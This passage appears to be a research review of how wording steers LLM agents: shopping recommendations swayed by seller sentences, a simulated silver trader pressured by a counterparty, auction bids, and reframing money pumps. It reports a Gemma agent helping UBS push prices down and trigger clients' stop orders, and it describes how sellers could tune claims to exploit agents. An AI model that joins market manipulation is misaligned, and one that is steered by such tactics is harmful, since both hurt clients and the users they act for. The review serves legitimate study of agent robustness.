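1. Take two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add the seller's sentence to one of them.
2. Ask the model which product it recommends. Repeat this 24 times for each pair, varying which product has the sentence and which comes first.
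3. Raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, up to 26%, and ask again at each step.
4. Find the premium at which the model chooses that product half the time. This is the sentence's price-equivalent.

The sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9% for GPT-4o, or about $17 on headphones that cost about $130. GPT-4o would usually recommend headphones described with this sentence over an otherwise identical pair, as long as the price difference was less than $17.

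The crossing point usually falls between two of the tested prices, so Buecheler and colleagues estimate it by drawing a straight line between the results at those prices. Suppose a model chose the product 53% of the time at a 12% premium and 33% of the time at 18%. The crossing point would be 12 + 6 × (53 − 50)/(53 − 33) = 12.9%.

This method separates sentences that look equally powerful when prices are equal. GPT-4o chose the best-selling headphones in every equal-price trial. It also chose a product 99% of the time when the only addition was a sentence about a printed serial number, but that sentence was worth only a 2.0% premium. Large effects on otherwise equal products, like those in the web shop, can therefore come from sentences worth very little money.

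The next table shows price-equivalents for headphones, as percentages of the price. The last column is a control without any added sentences, and shows how often the model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%.

| Model | Best seller, 10,000 customers | Expert endorsement | Few left in stock | Gain instead of loss wording | Chose dearer identical product |
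|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 or below | 7.6 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Nova Micro | above 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | above 110 | 44% |
| Jev | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0% |

Jev, from TypeSafe AI, gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Price barely affects the choices of Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, so its very high figures don't mean that best-seller claims affect it more than they affect other models.

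GPT-4o distinguished fairly well between relevant and irrelevant endorsements. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6% and "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9%. An endorsement from someone who knows the product is useful evidence if it is true, so part of the premium may be reasonable, although the models had no way to check whether the endorsement was true.

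The exact percentages are uncertain. Each condition used only six pairs of products, and for the best-seller claim the results for individual pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Rewording the request changed the premiums for strong claims by up to about 8 percentage points. The models answered one question with one word, without browsing, and no people took the same test. Only GPT-4o and Jev were tested on the complete set of sentences.

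### Gain and loss wording on a product page

One comparison in the audit directly tests gain-loss framing. One product card reads "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", and the other reads "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences give the same return rate, so a preference for the first violates description invariance. For GPT-4o, the gain wording was worth 22.3% of the price on headphones, or about $29 on a $130 pair, and more than 26% on coffee machines.

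Buecheler and colleagues also rewrote numbers without changing their tone, replacing "25% of shoppers" with "1 in 4 shoppers" and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 with 9.6 out of 10. Each change had a price-equivalent of about zero for GPT-4o, so its preference for the "keep" sentence isn't just a reaction to any change of format.

The 22.3% does not measure loss aversion, however, because neither sentence offers the model a gain to weigh against a loss. A preference for products described in positive words would produce the same result. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev showed no effect, so not all models have this preference.

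The premium also exaggerates how attractive the wording is compared with other claims. In a simple model of choice,

price-equivalent = attraction of the sentence / sensitivity to price

In the fitted curves, each extra percentage point of price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing the product by about 0.1 with the gain wording and about 0.3 with the best-seller claim. The same type of fit gives price-equivalents of 19.5% for the gain wording and 14.6% for the best-seller claim. Multiplying each by its price sensitivity gives an attraction of about 2.0 for the gain wording and 4.4 for the best-seller claim. The gain wording seems to have had the higher price-equivalent because GPT-4o was less sensitive to price in those trials. At equal prices, it chose the product with the gain wording only 72% of the time.

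### Sorting the other manipulations

Most of the other manipulations in these studies test something else, even when the name suggests losses.

| Manipulation | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One fact in gain or loss wording | Buyers keep it / buyers return it | Gain-loss framing |
| Bad news about a product | Final sale; newer version available | Response to a new drawback |
| Better terms | Lower price; free shipping; second item free | Response to a real benefit |
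| Claims about other people | Best seller; expert recommendation | Social proof and authority |
| Limited supply | Only a few left | Scarcity |
| Preselected or recommended basket | Default; suggestion | Defaults and suggestibility |
| Cheaper information | Highlighted row | Search under different costs |
| Order on the page | First or second product | Position effect |

Cherep and colleagues call the final-sale and newer-version sentences "negative framing", citing Tversky and Kahneman. But both sentences add a fact instead of restating one. A product that can't be returned is a worse purchase, and a newer model is a reason to reconsider the old one, so avoiding those products doesn't violate description invariance. The web shop's average nudge effect also includes "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which halves the price per item and had the second-largest effect of the ten sentences.

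Scarcity and defaults are harder to classify. A warning that stock is running out could make the agent treat a missed purchase as a loss, but it may also suggest that the product is popular. In the audit, the warning was worth at most 2% for any model that took both price and wording into account, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the product that carried it. A default could become a reference point, so that declining it counts as a loss. But in the basket game, the default also saves the cost of looking and is better than a random basket, which is enough to explain why a model would take it.

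Neither shopping study tests the effect of a reference price. A test would show the same current price with and without a higher former price, so that only the apparent saving changed. Lowering the current price doesn't isolate this effect, because the buyer then actually pays less.

Position effects are the clearest case of suggestibility that involves no gain or loss. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product it saw first by 89 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35 points. In the audit, being listed first was alone worth 1% of the price for GPT-4o and 14% for GPT-4o mini.

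### The seller's page and the user's instructions

A seller controls the text on a product page, and the platform usually controls the order of products and the defaults. Neither can normally rewrite the user's instructions to the agent, but a seller can still influence its choice through the page text. A single true sentence there can have more effect than a 10% discount.

Sellers can also test which claim works best. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine claims on five pairs of headphones with GPT-4o, then retested the best one for each pair. Its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine. A seller would have to repeat the test for each model, because a claim that works on GPT-4o may have little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

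A filter against malicious text might not catch such claims. Cherep, quoted in Dolan (2026), *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, argues that attacks can potentially be detected and removed, but nudges are a normal part of the places where people and agents make decisions.

However, the user's instructions can strongly change how agents respond to nudges. In the web shop, Cherep and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of the user. When the description said that the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the effect of nudges nearly disappeared and occasionally reversed, while price and rating still affected the agents' choices. The agents followed the nudge almost every time and largely ignored price and rating when told that the user "highly values recommendations from experts".

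Other descriptions had similar effects. An agent told that its user had a tight budget focused on price at the expense of other features. The instructions tended to make one feature dominate the choice, rather than modestly change how much each feature counted.

A user's preference can therefore protect them from a seller's tactics, but sellers can also exploit it. A seller who guesses that many buyers have told their agents to trust experts can add an endorsement, and one who expects tight budgets can make a poor product slightly cheaper than a good one. An instruction to distrust experts also doesn't cover best-seller claims or the order of the products. Users would probably do better to specify things a seller can't easily fake, such as a maximum price and the features they need, but the web-shop study didn't test such instructions.

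## Loss framing of agents that trade and bid

A trading agent can receive messages from the same counterparty over a long period, with the counterparty choosing the wording of each, while a shopping agent may read a seller's page only once. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) tested whether the wording of such messages could draw an agent into market manipulation. The single-author manuscript was still in progress when last updated in November 2026.

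### A silver trader and its counterparty

Margolin had Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank. The counterparty is UBS, whose messages are based on chats quoted in a real lawsuit over silver prices. Each episode has 46 chats dated from 2007 to 2013, including some on five trading days in 2011, and is about 40,000 tokens long. On trading days, the agent gets a market update every 15 minutes. It then briefly explains its reasoning, places an order or holds, and can reply to UBS.

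The updates also list the clients' stop orders. A sell stop is an order for the bank to sell a client's silver if the price falls to a set level. A trader who pushes the price down to that level forces the client to sell cheaply.

UBS asks for help moving the price six times per episode. In the neutral wording, the first request is "Can you help me push silver down?", and the other wordings add a sentence to it. UBS keeps the same style of wording in all 58 of its messages. Each wording is used in ten episodes, which gives 60 requests per wording. The agent "went along" if it traded in the direction UBS wanted.

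| Wording | Added to the first request | Went along | 95% interval | Clients' losses, ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 5% | 0–10% | $0.76 million |
| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 10% | 2–18% | $1.21 million |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 25% | 15–33% | $1.77 million |
| Credit | Gain wording, plus "your weight makes that happen" | 18% | 10–27% | $1.27 million |
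| Blame | Loss wording, plus "you're the one I need to change that" | 33% | 25–43% | $2.81 million |

Results with loss, credit and blame wording all differed significantly from results with neutral wording, but results with gain wording did not. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of framing, because the neutral request includes no reason to help and doesn't mention the agent's own interests. Any added reason might have made the agent more willing to help.

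Comparing loss with gain wording avoids most of this problem. The difference is 15 points both without the remark about responsibility (25% against 10%) and with it (33% against 18%). The estimated effect in Margolin's regression is also 15.0 points, with a standard error of 4.7.

Nearly all of the effect comes from the first two requests, on 7 and 12 January. Under loss or blame wording, agents went along with the first request 75% of the time and the second 80% of the time, compared with 45% and 40% under gain or credit wording. They went along with the four later requests 4 times out of 80 under loss or blame wording and never under gain or credit wording. Every episode had the same requests in the same order, so the effect of the wording may have faded, or the later requests may have been harder to go along with.

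The agent's replies to UBS showed a different pattern. On days with chat but no trading, it agreed to 80% of UBS's requests and proposals under loss wording, 20% under neutral wording and 13% under gain wording. It kept agreeing after it had mostly stopped trading along with UBS. But Margolin added this measure after the runs, and the agent gives up nothing by making a promise on a day without trading.

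### What else could explain the 15 points

The loss and gain sentences describe different outcomes. Suppose a desk has bet on a fall by selling borrowed silver at $28.00, and the price is now $28.44. The desk loses money if the price stays there, and it still loses money if the price drops to $28.20, so the loss sentence is true and the gain sentence is false. In the one market update that Margolin prints, the agent has no position, so neither sentence is true of its desk.

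The second request, for a trade at a particular price (a print), is closer to a proper test. The loss version says that neither desk has anything to show without the print, and the gain version says that both desks do with it. The gap was 40 points, compared with 30 at the first request. However, these figures also include blame and credit wording, which differ in other ways.

Gain wording may also have made the request sound more suspicious. When UBS asked for help moving the price, the agent mentioned manipulation or other misconduct in its reasoning in 38% of replies under gain wording, 17% under neutral wording and none under loss wording. An offer of profit sounds like an invitation to a scheme, and a shared loss sounds more like a plea for help. The model could react to this difference without weighing losses more heavily than gains. But when Margolin asked the model directly whether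 the request was manipulation, the probability of a "yes" was nearly the same after loss wording (12%) and gain wording (15%), which is evidence against this explanation.

Trading in the direction UBS wanted doesn't prove cooperation either, because the agent may have had its own reasons for the trade. Under loss wording, the agent agreed in words to 20 of the 60 requests and traded as requested on 15, but it did both on only two. In some cases the intent to cooperate was clear. For example, one agent wrote that it would sell to help trigger a client's stop so that UBS could benefit.

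Margolin also altered the model's internal activations using patterns from emotional texts, and the effects depended on whether the change lasted for one decision or a whole episode.

### Memos about past results

In another experiment, UBS's messages stayed neutral and the agent's own management sent a memo. One version reported a $4 million loss and warned that another loss would close the desk. Another reported a $4 million profit and promised expansion after a further gain. Because the memos describe different facts, the experiment tests how an agent responds to prior gains and losses rather than to wording alone.

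Before its first chat of the day, the agent traded an average of 18,000 ounces after a neutral memo, 217,000 after the profit memo and 349,000 after the loss memo. It complied with 1 of 30 requests from UBS after the neutral memo, 5 of 30 after the profit memo and none of 30 after the loss memo. The loss memo made the agent trade about 19 times as much as the neutral memo did without making it more cooperative, which suggests that the effect of UBS's loss wording wasn't just a general increase in trading.

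Margolin relates the extra trading to the human tendencies to take risks to recover a loss and to bet more freely with recent winnings. The agent's trading fits both, but each memo also included a statement that the desk's future depended on its next result, which could have made the agent trade more even without a past gain or loss. There were only five episodes per memo.

### Repeating the test

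Three further experiments with Gemma kept UBS's wordings and added a management memo, a second bank that endorsed each request, or both. The difference between loss and gain wording, averaged over the versions with and without personal responsibility, was 10, 12.5 and 8 points. The result persisted under added pressure, but these experiments used the same model and the same six requests in the same order.

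Margolin also repeated the original experiment on Ministral 3 14B, with five episodes per wording. The model complied with 27% of requests under neutral wording, 23% under loss, 20% under gain, 33% under blame and 13% under credit. None of the other wordings differed significantly from neutral, so the main result did not replicate.

The neutral figure is unreliable, though. Ministral never went along in three of the five neutral episodes, but went along with 83% and 50% of requests in the other two. The loss-gain comparison doesn't depend on these episodes. Ministral went along with 17 of 60 requests under the loss and blame framings combined, and 10 of 60 under gain and credit, a difference of about 12 percentage points in the same direction as Gemma's. With so few episodes and so much variation between them, this difference could easily be chance, so it neither confirms the effect nor rules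 it out.

### Loss wording in an auction

Margolin's market has no single correct trade to compare the agent's choices with. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) used a second-price auction, in which the best bid is known. Three bidders each submit one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder, who doesn't know the highest rival bid. Bidding $30 is best for the following reasons:

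- Bidding $25 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30. If it is $27, the bidder loses the auction and misses a $3 profit.
- Bidding $35 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35. If it is $32, the bidder wins and loses $2.
- In every other case, all three bids give the same result.

A bid other than the true value is therefore a dominated choice, meaning it never does better and sometimes does worse, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk.

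Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, with values from $0 to $49. All four tended to bid too little. The loss version of the prompt gave the bidder a starting sum and described outcomes as losses from it. The endowment version described the payment as a deduction from a starting sum. Another version asked the model to compare the prices at which it would sell and buy the item. The table gives averages in dollars.

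| Wording | Bid minus true value | Size of error, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −2.67 | 3.13 |
| Gain | −2.51 | 3.06 |
| Loss | −3.44 | 3.73 |
| Endowment | −3.40 | 4.00 |
| Selling and buying price | −2.17 | 2.46 |

(The two figures for standard wording come from slightly different sets of bids.)

Loss wording lowered the average bid by another 77 cents, and endowment wording by another 73 cents. But neither wording increased the size of the error by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of tests, and under loss wording the error grew for three models but shrank for Claude. This is at most weak evidence that loss wording makes models bid less.

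Underbidding by a few dollars wouldn't cost the bidder much. If the item is worth $30 to the bidder and both rivals bid their true values, bidding $30 earns about $3.75 on average. Bidding $2.67 less reduces that by about 8 cents, and bidding $3.44 less reduces it by about 14 cents. A seller would have no reason to use this wording, since lower bids tend to lower the price.

Zhu and colleagues remark that simple loss aversion would predict the opposite effect, with higher bids under loss wording. That holds if the bidder counts failing to win the item as the loss. But if the payment is a loss and the item a gain, a bidder with value v and loss aversion λ would pay at most v/λ, which is $25 when λ = 1.2 and the value is $30. Lower bids under loss wording are therefore compatible with loss aversion, but they don't demonstrate it. The models' short written plans suggest a more ordinary mistake.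 The most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

Newer models made almost no errors under the standard wording, with an average error of 3 cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But some of them were sensitive to a different rewording. When Zhu and colleagues described the highest rival bid as the "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average, often because it worked out the best bid for another type of auction. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Because the new description left the rules unchanged, Claude's shift violates description invariance. The violation is much larger than any the loss wording produced, even though the new description mentioned neither gains nor losses.

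### Whether the effect builds up over many steps

The loss wording in the auction affected a single bid, so the result doesn't show whether such an effect persists. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version, without the loss wording, in which the price rises and each bidder repeatedly decides whether to stay. All four older models bid closer to their true values in this version, so splitting a decision into steps can reduce errors.

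Margolin's experiment has many steps, and it tests whether the effect of the wording accumulates. Margolin returned to saved decisions, changed the wording of either the latest request or the earlier conversation, and measured the probability that the next order would favor UBS. Framing the earlier conversation had a larger effect than framing the latest request. The probability was 18% when everything was neutral, 25 to 30% when only the latest request was framed, and 34 to 45% when only the earlier conversation was.

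But a history of gain wording had almost the same effect as a history of loss wording (41% and 44%), so the accumulated effect isn't specific to losses. These probabilities also differ greatly from what the agent did, since with gain wording throughout it went along with only 10% of requests, compared with a measured probability of about 41%. One reason may be that Margolin replaced the agent's own reasoning with a fixed neutral line before measuring the probability.

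The agent's own replies are part of this history. When Margolin replaced them with scripted messages agreeing with UBS, the probability rose by about 15 points. A counterparty might therefore gain more by getting the agent to make an early promise than by continuing to pressure it. But adding the real trader's old messages to the history as if the agent had written them didn't significantly increase its trading with UBS, so not every record of past agreement has this effect.

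### Gains and losses along the way

An agent's reference point can also move over many steps. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a share bought at $300 that has fallen from a peak of $400 to $350, which is a $50 gain from the purchase price but a $50 loss from the peak.

Selling a share can also reset the reference point. In earlier experiments, people took more risk after a loss on paper but less after the same loss was realised, for example by transferring the money. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, described such outcomes to language models and asked for their next wager. Large paper losses raised the wagers, as they do in people. But the models also wagered more after larger realised losses than after a small one, the opposite of the human pattern. The main analysis didn't directly compare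 paper and realised losses of the same size. Each model also read about the losing bet in a single prompt rather than placing it.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machines repeatedly. After a loss, the models sometimes made recovering the original stake their new goal and used it to justify a much larger bet. Five of the six models wrote about chasing losses more often when they could vary their bets. These counts come from a keyword search, so they measure how the models explained their bets, not how much they risked.

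In Ouyang and Sui (2026), *Dissecting AI Trading*, agents based on 14 models traded a share in a simulated market over 20 periods and kept notes from one period to the next. They showed a strong disposition effect, selling more readily at a gain than at a loss. Yee and Sharma had found the reverse in GPT-4o-mini when they asked it for single answers. However, selling at a gain can be sensible in this market. A share pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earns 5%, so a share is always worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, and selling well above 14 is a good trade whatever the agent paid.

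The instructions given to trading agents can also have lasting effects. Ouyang and Sui found that prompts designed to suppress particular biases made price bubbles smaller, while prompts designed to amplify them made bubbles larger. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared 16 strongly loss-averse simulated traders with 16 weakly loss-averse ones. In all four models tested, the strongly loss-averse traders were more likely to keep their trading style after losses, although the effect was weaker in DeepSeek. Yee and Sharma's loss-averse persona had changed single answers, and this simulation suggests that such a persona can also affect a series of trades. But keeping a style after a loss could be inertia, and neither simulation compared gain and loss wordings of the same facts.

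Models and people can also make similar choices on average but behave differently from one step to the next. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models and people chose repeatedly between options and learned from the payoffs. Overall, both gave too little weight to rare events, but the models reacted to their most recent results very differently from people. An agent whose average choices look human may therefore respond to its latest loss in a way that experiments on people would not predict.

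## Whether reframing can make an agent lose for certain

Reframing can steer an agent into a single choice that favours the seller. A shopping agent may pick more expensive headphones because of a sentence on the page, or a trading agent may agree to a request because it mentions a shared loss. The agent may still do well, because the headphones may be good or the price may move in its favour. A money pump, by contrast, is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a certain loss.

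A seller can steer an agent if the wording can tip just one of its choices, but a money pump works only if the agent's choices conflict with each other. A seller could therefore steer even a perfectly consistent agent by telling it only part of the truth, but could not use it as a money pump.

### Two sensible choices that lose $10

People can lock in a loss without any repeated trading. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people in 1981 to look at two decisions together and then make both:

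- Take $240 for certain (A), or a 25% chance of $1,000 (B).
- Accept a certain loss of $750 (C), or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D).

A was the choice of 84% and D of 87%. The combination of A and D was the most popular, at 73%, and only 3% chose B and C. Adding up the amounts shows the problem:

| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | +$240 | −$760 | −$510 |
| B and C | +$250 | −$750 | −$500 |

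The popular pair is $10 worse in both cases, so it is dominated. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the pairs already added up, all of them chose B and C.

The $10 loss is guaranteed only if one draw settles both gambles, so that B pays exactly when D costs nothing. With separate draws, D could cost nothing when B would also have paid nothing, and someone holding A and D would then do better than someone holding B and C. Even so, A and D would offer worse amounts than B and C at the same probabilities. A counterparty who wanted a sure $10 would tie both gambles to one draw, then persuade an agent holding B and C to swap B for A and C for D.

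Neither choice is a mistake on its own. B is worth $250 on average, so choosing A gives up an average of $10 for certainty, which is ordinary risk aversion. C and D both lose $750 on average, but D brings back the uncertainty that the person gave up $10 to avoid. Someone who chose A and C would lose exactly $510, which could be a reasonable price for safety.

As in the disease problem, the curvature of the value function can explain the popular choices without loss aversion. With an exponent of 0.88 and probabilities taken at face value, A is worth 124.3 and B 109.1, while C is worth −338.9λ and D −327.4λ.

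People make this mistake because they judge the two decisions separately. Economists call this narrow bracketing (*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, 2021). Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in 2009, with and without real incentives (*Revealing Choice Bracketing*, 2020). Across their versions and the original ones, more than 28% of people chose the dominated pair (*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, 2021).

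*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves that a chooser who always avoids dominated combinations cannot use any nontrivial form of bracketing. An agent that maximises average payoff is safe, because it gets the same answer whether it judges deals separately or together. Most other agents that judge deals one at a time could end up with a dominated combination, even if each of their choices looks sensible.

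No one seems to have repeated the paired decisions with a language model. An agent that maximised average payoff would take B, so it could never end up with the dominated pair, A and D. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested mostly maximised average payoff. GPT-3 tended to take sure gains and gamble on losses, so it would have been more likely to choose A and D.

A capable model might well add up the amounts if both decisions were in the same prompt. But if a company gave each decision to a separate copy of the model, neither copy could add them up, however capable it was.

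### How a reframing pump would work

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example of a money pump with two goods. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Tuesday. A consumer buys one apple and two pears on Monday, then two apples and one pear on Tuesday, paying $5 each time. On each day, the other basket would have cost $4. A trader who buys the $4 basket and sells the consumer the $5 one on both days finishes with the same stock of fruit and a $2 profit.

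The consumer has spent $10 on fruit that would have cost $8 if bought in the opposite order. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader can extract in this way equals the least the consumer must be overpaying, whatever their tastes. The example involves people's purchases, not language models, but it shows that the profit from a money pump depends on how inconsistent the buyer is.

A reframing pump would change the descriptions instead of the prices. Suppose an agent has $600,000 at risk and holds a gamble that has a one-in-three chance of saving all of it and otherwise saves nothing.

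1. A counterparty offers a plan that will certainly save $200,000, and charges $100 to switch. The agent accepts.
2. The counterparty then describes the same plan as a certain loss of $400,000, and charges $100 to switch back to the gamble. The agent accepts.
3. The agent now has its original gamble and $200 less, whatever the gamble's result.

This argument has four premises:

- Wording reverses the agent's choice.
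- The counterparty controls the wording.
- The agent pays to switch each time.
- The agent doesn't notice the cycle.

GPT-4.1's shares of safe choices without cards, 100% under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, show how often the cycle might succeed. If a fee changed nothing and each choice were independent of the last, the full cycle would succeed

1.00 × (1 − 0.38) = 62%

of the time. This is arithmetic under an untested assumption. Chandramouli and Gernand started a new conversation for every choice and charged no fees, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1 would pay to switch or notice the cycle.

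Some of the 62% could come from random choice instead of reframing. The same calculation would give 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 24% if the counterparty used loss wording for both trades, and zero if it used gain wording for both. The average also covers four topics, so the cycle might work nearly always on some and rarely on others.

Under loss wording, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 89% of the time when it could read two information cards and 96% of the time when it could read four. This would reduce the cycle's success rate to 11% with two cards and 4% with four.

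A refusal wouldn't necessarily end the cycle. If the agent's answers were independent, a counterparty who offered the switch back to the gamble up to three times would succeed with probability 1 − 0.38³ ≈ 95%. An agent that remembered its earlier refusals might be harder to persuade.

### Where the argument can fail

Wording doesn't reverse every model's choice. It only weakened GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the safe option. If two options have the same average payoff, wording might sway a model that maximises average payoff, but the model would refuse to pay a fee to switch because the fee makes switching the worse option.

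More recent models can still give inconsistent answers. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models often chose a safer bet over a riskier one but set a higher selling price for the riskier bet. Separate judgements were often inconsistent even at the highest reasoning settings.

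This type of reversal could also create a money pump. Suppose a model values the safer bet at $10 and the riskier one at $12, but prefers the safer bet when it has to choose. A trader could sell it the riskier bet for $12, let it swap that bet for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $10, making $2. This cycle would require switching between choosing and pricing, but no gain or loss wording. It would work only if the model would also buy at its selling price, which the post doesn't establish because its question was about selling.

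The counterparty has less control over the wording in a cycle of trades than in a single offer, because by the second trade the agent has read the plan described both as a gain and as a loss. The agent could also convert every offer to a standard form before deciding, as in probability canonicalization. And the counterparty must be able to supply both options and take back whichever one the agent gives up.

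Most framing experiments test a choice between two free options, which also differs from paying to switch. The fee is a certain loss, and the agent must give up something it already holds. If its current holding is its reference point, loss aversion would make it harder to pump. With λ = 2 and value proportional to money, it would give up a sure $100 only for at least $200.

GPT-4o's preference for headphones that buyers "keep" is some evidence that a model will accept a worse price because of wording. But the model made only one recommendation, and it didn't have to give up a product or pay to reverse an earlier choice.

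### Whether an agent would notice

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing whether a model would notice a cycle in its preferences. They took random sets of six cards from the card game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they would rather have from each possible pair. A model had a preference cycle if, for example, it preferred card A to card B, B to C, and C to A.

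GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When Lucassen and colleagues showed GPT-4 one of its cycles and asked whether to keep or remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six versions of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes did not.

Both models are old, and the experiment involved no trades or fees. GPT-4 was also told about the cycle, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have spotted one during a negotiation. An agent with a record of its trades could follow a simple rule, such as never paying to return to an option it paid to leave. That rule wouldn't help if the counterparty spread the trades over conversations with no shared memory, or over several agents working for the same owner.

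Trading in circles isn't always a money pump. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, two GPT-6 Astra agents had to meet revenue targets for their companies. In every run, each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue, but the payments canceled out, so neither profited at the other's expense.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the same kind of deal because the revenue would have no economic substance. This suggests that it can recognise a circular trade when the other party proposes it openly, as GPT-6 Astra did, but someone running a money pump would try to make each trade look separate.

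### How strongly models prefer one option

The profit from each trade in a pump depends on how much the agent will pay to switch. Buchanan and Foster (2026) give evidence on this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where twelve models chose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

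A transitive chooser who prefers portfolio A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Eleven of the models passed this test at least 95.7% of the time, and four of them always passed. The other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 85.7% of the time. The paper's discussion gives 95.7% as the lowest result, but its table includes the Haiku figure. Buchanan and Foster asked Haiku about each pair only 25 times in each order, so chance could have produced some of its apparent cycles when it had almost no preference.

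This is good evidence against cycles under a single wording, but it doesn't rule out a reframing pump. Each test kept the same wording throughout, so a model could be perfectly transitive under both gain wording and loss wording and still reverse a preference when the wording changes from one to the other. Even neutral changes to the instructions had some effect. One paraphrase lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 98.6% to 89.0%.

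Buchanan and Foster also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove the effect of position. Averaging makes sense for measuring preferences, but a counterparty can choose the order of the options and exploit the effect.

In the study, the seven open models sometimes chose the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. They did this in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both return and risk, in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of comparisons where the portfolios were about equally attractive according to the model's fitted preferences.

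Position therefore mattered mainly when a model was close to indifferent. Buchanan and Foster claim in one passage that position affects choices only when the portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequence, but their own figure of 14% contradicts this.

Adding an irrelevant option had a similar effect. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, which should not have changed the odds between those two. But by a rough conversion of the average scores, the odds changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B, the most sensitive model, and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, the least sensitive.

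A 15-fold drop in the odds of choosing A over B has little effect when the preference is strong. If the model chose A 99.9% of the time, A's share would fall only to about 98.5%, but a 60% share could fall to about 9%.

### Why near indifference limits the loss per trade

A simplified version of Buchanan and Foster's model shows how large a fee position could support. The log-odds of choosing the first portfolio are

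b + κ(V₁ − V₂), where V = μ − r(σ² + μ²)

Here b is the advantage of being listed first, and κ is how strongly the choice responds to the portfolios' values. In the formula for V, μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and r is the model's risk aversion.

If the two portfolios are identical, V₁ − V₂ is zero and only position affects the choice. A fee f on the first portfolio changes the log-odds of choosing it to about b − κf, so the model still chooses it more often than not if f is below b/κ. For Qwen 3 14B, the limit is 1.38/0.63, or about 2.2 percentage points of return, which is $220 a year on a $10,000 portfolio.

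The last column of the table gives this estimate for each open model. The estimate leaves out the small effect of μ² on the fee. Buchanan and Foster didn't charge any fees.

| Model | Passed transitivity test | Same position chosen, return against risk | Same position chosen, equal value | Break-even fee, points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 98.3% | 16% | 39% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 95.7% | 20% | 53% | 1.0 |
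| Gemma 4 31B | 96.8% | 4% | 36% | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.4% | 9% | 43% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 18% | 27% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 14% | 38% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 15% | 59% | 3.6 |

Near-indifference limits the fee, but not always to a small amount. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest break-even fee because it responds only weakly to return and risk, not because it strongly prefers the first position. (Gemma 4 favoured the second position, so its figure applies to a fee on the second portfolio.) The estimates are also unstable, as Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position in the main set of portfolios and the second in randomly drawn sets.

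The models never chose a clearly worse portfolio, but they might still pay a small fee. The experiment varied returns in steps of one percentage point and standard deviations in steps of five, so it never tested an option that was worse by only, say, a tenth of a point.

Small losses could still add up if the agent didn't notice the cycle. A fee of 0.1% of the portfolio, charged 100 times, would take about 10% of it.

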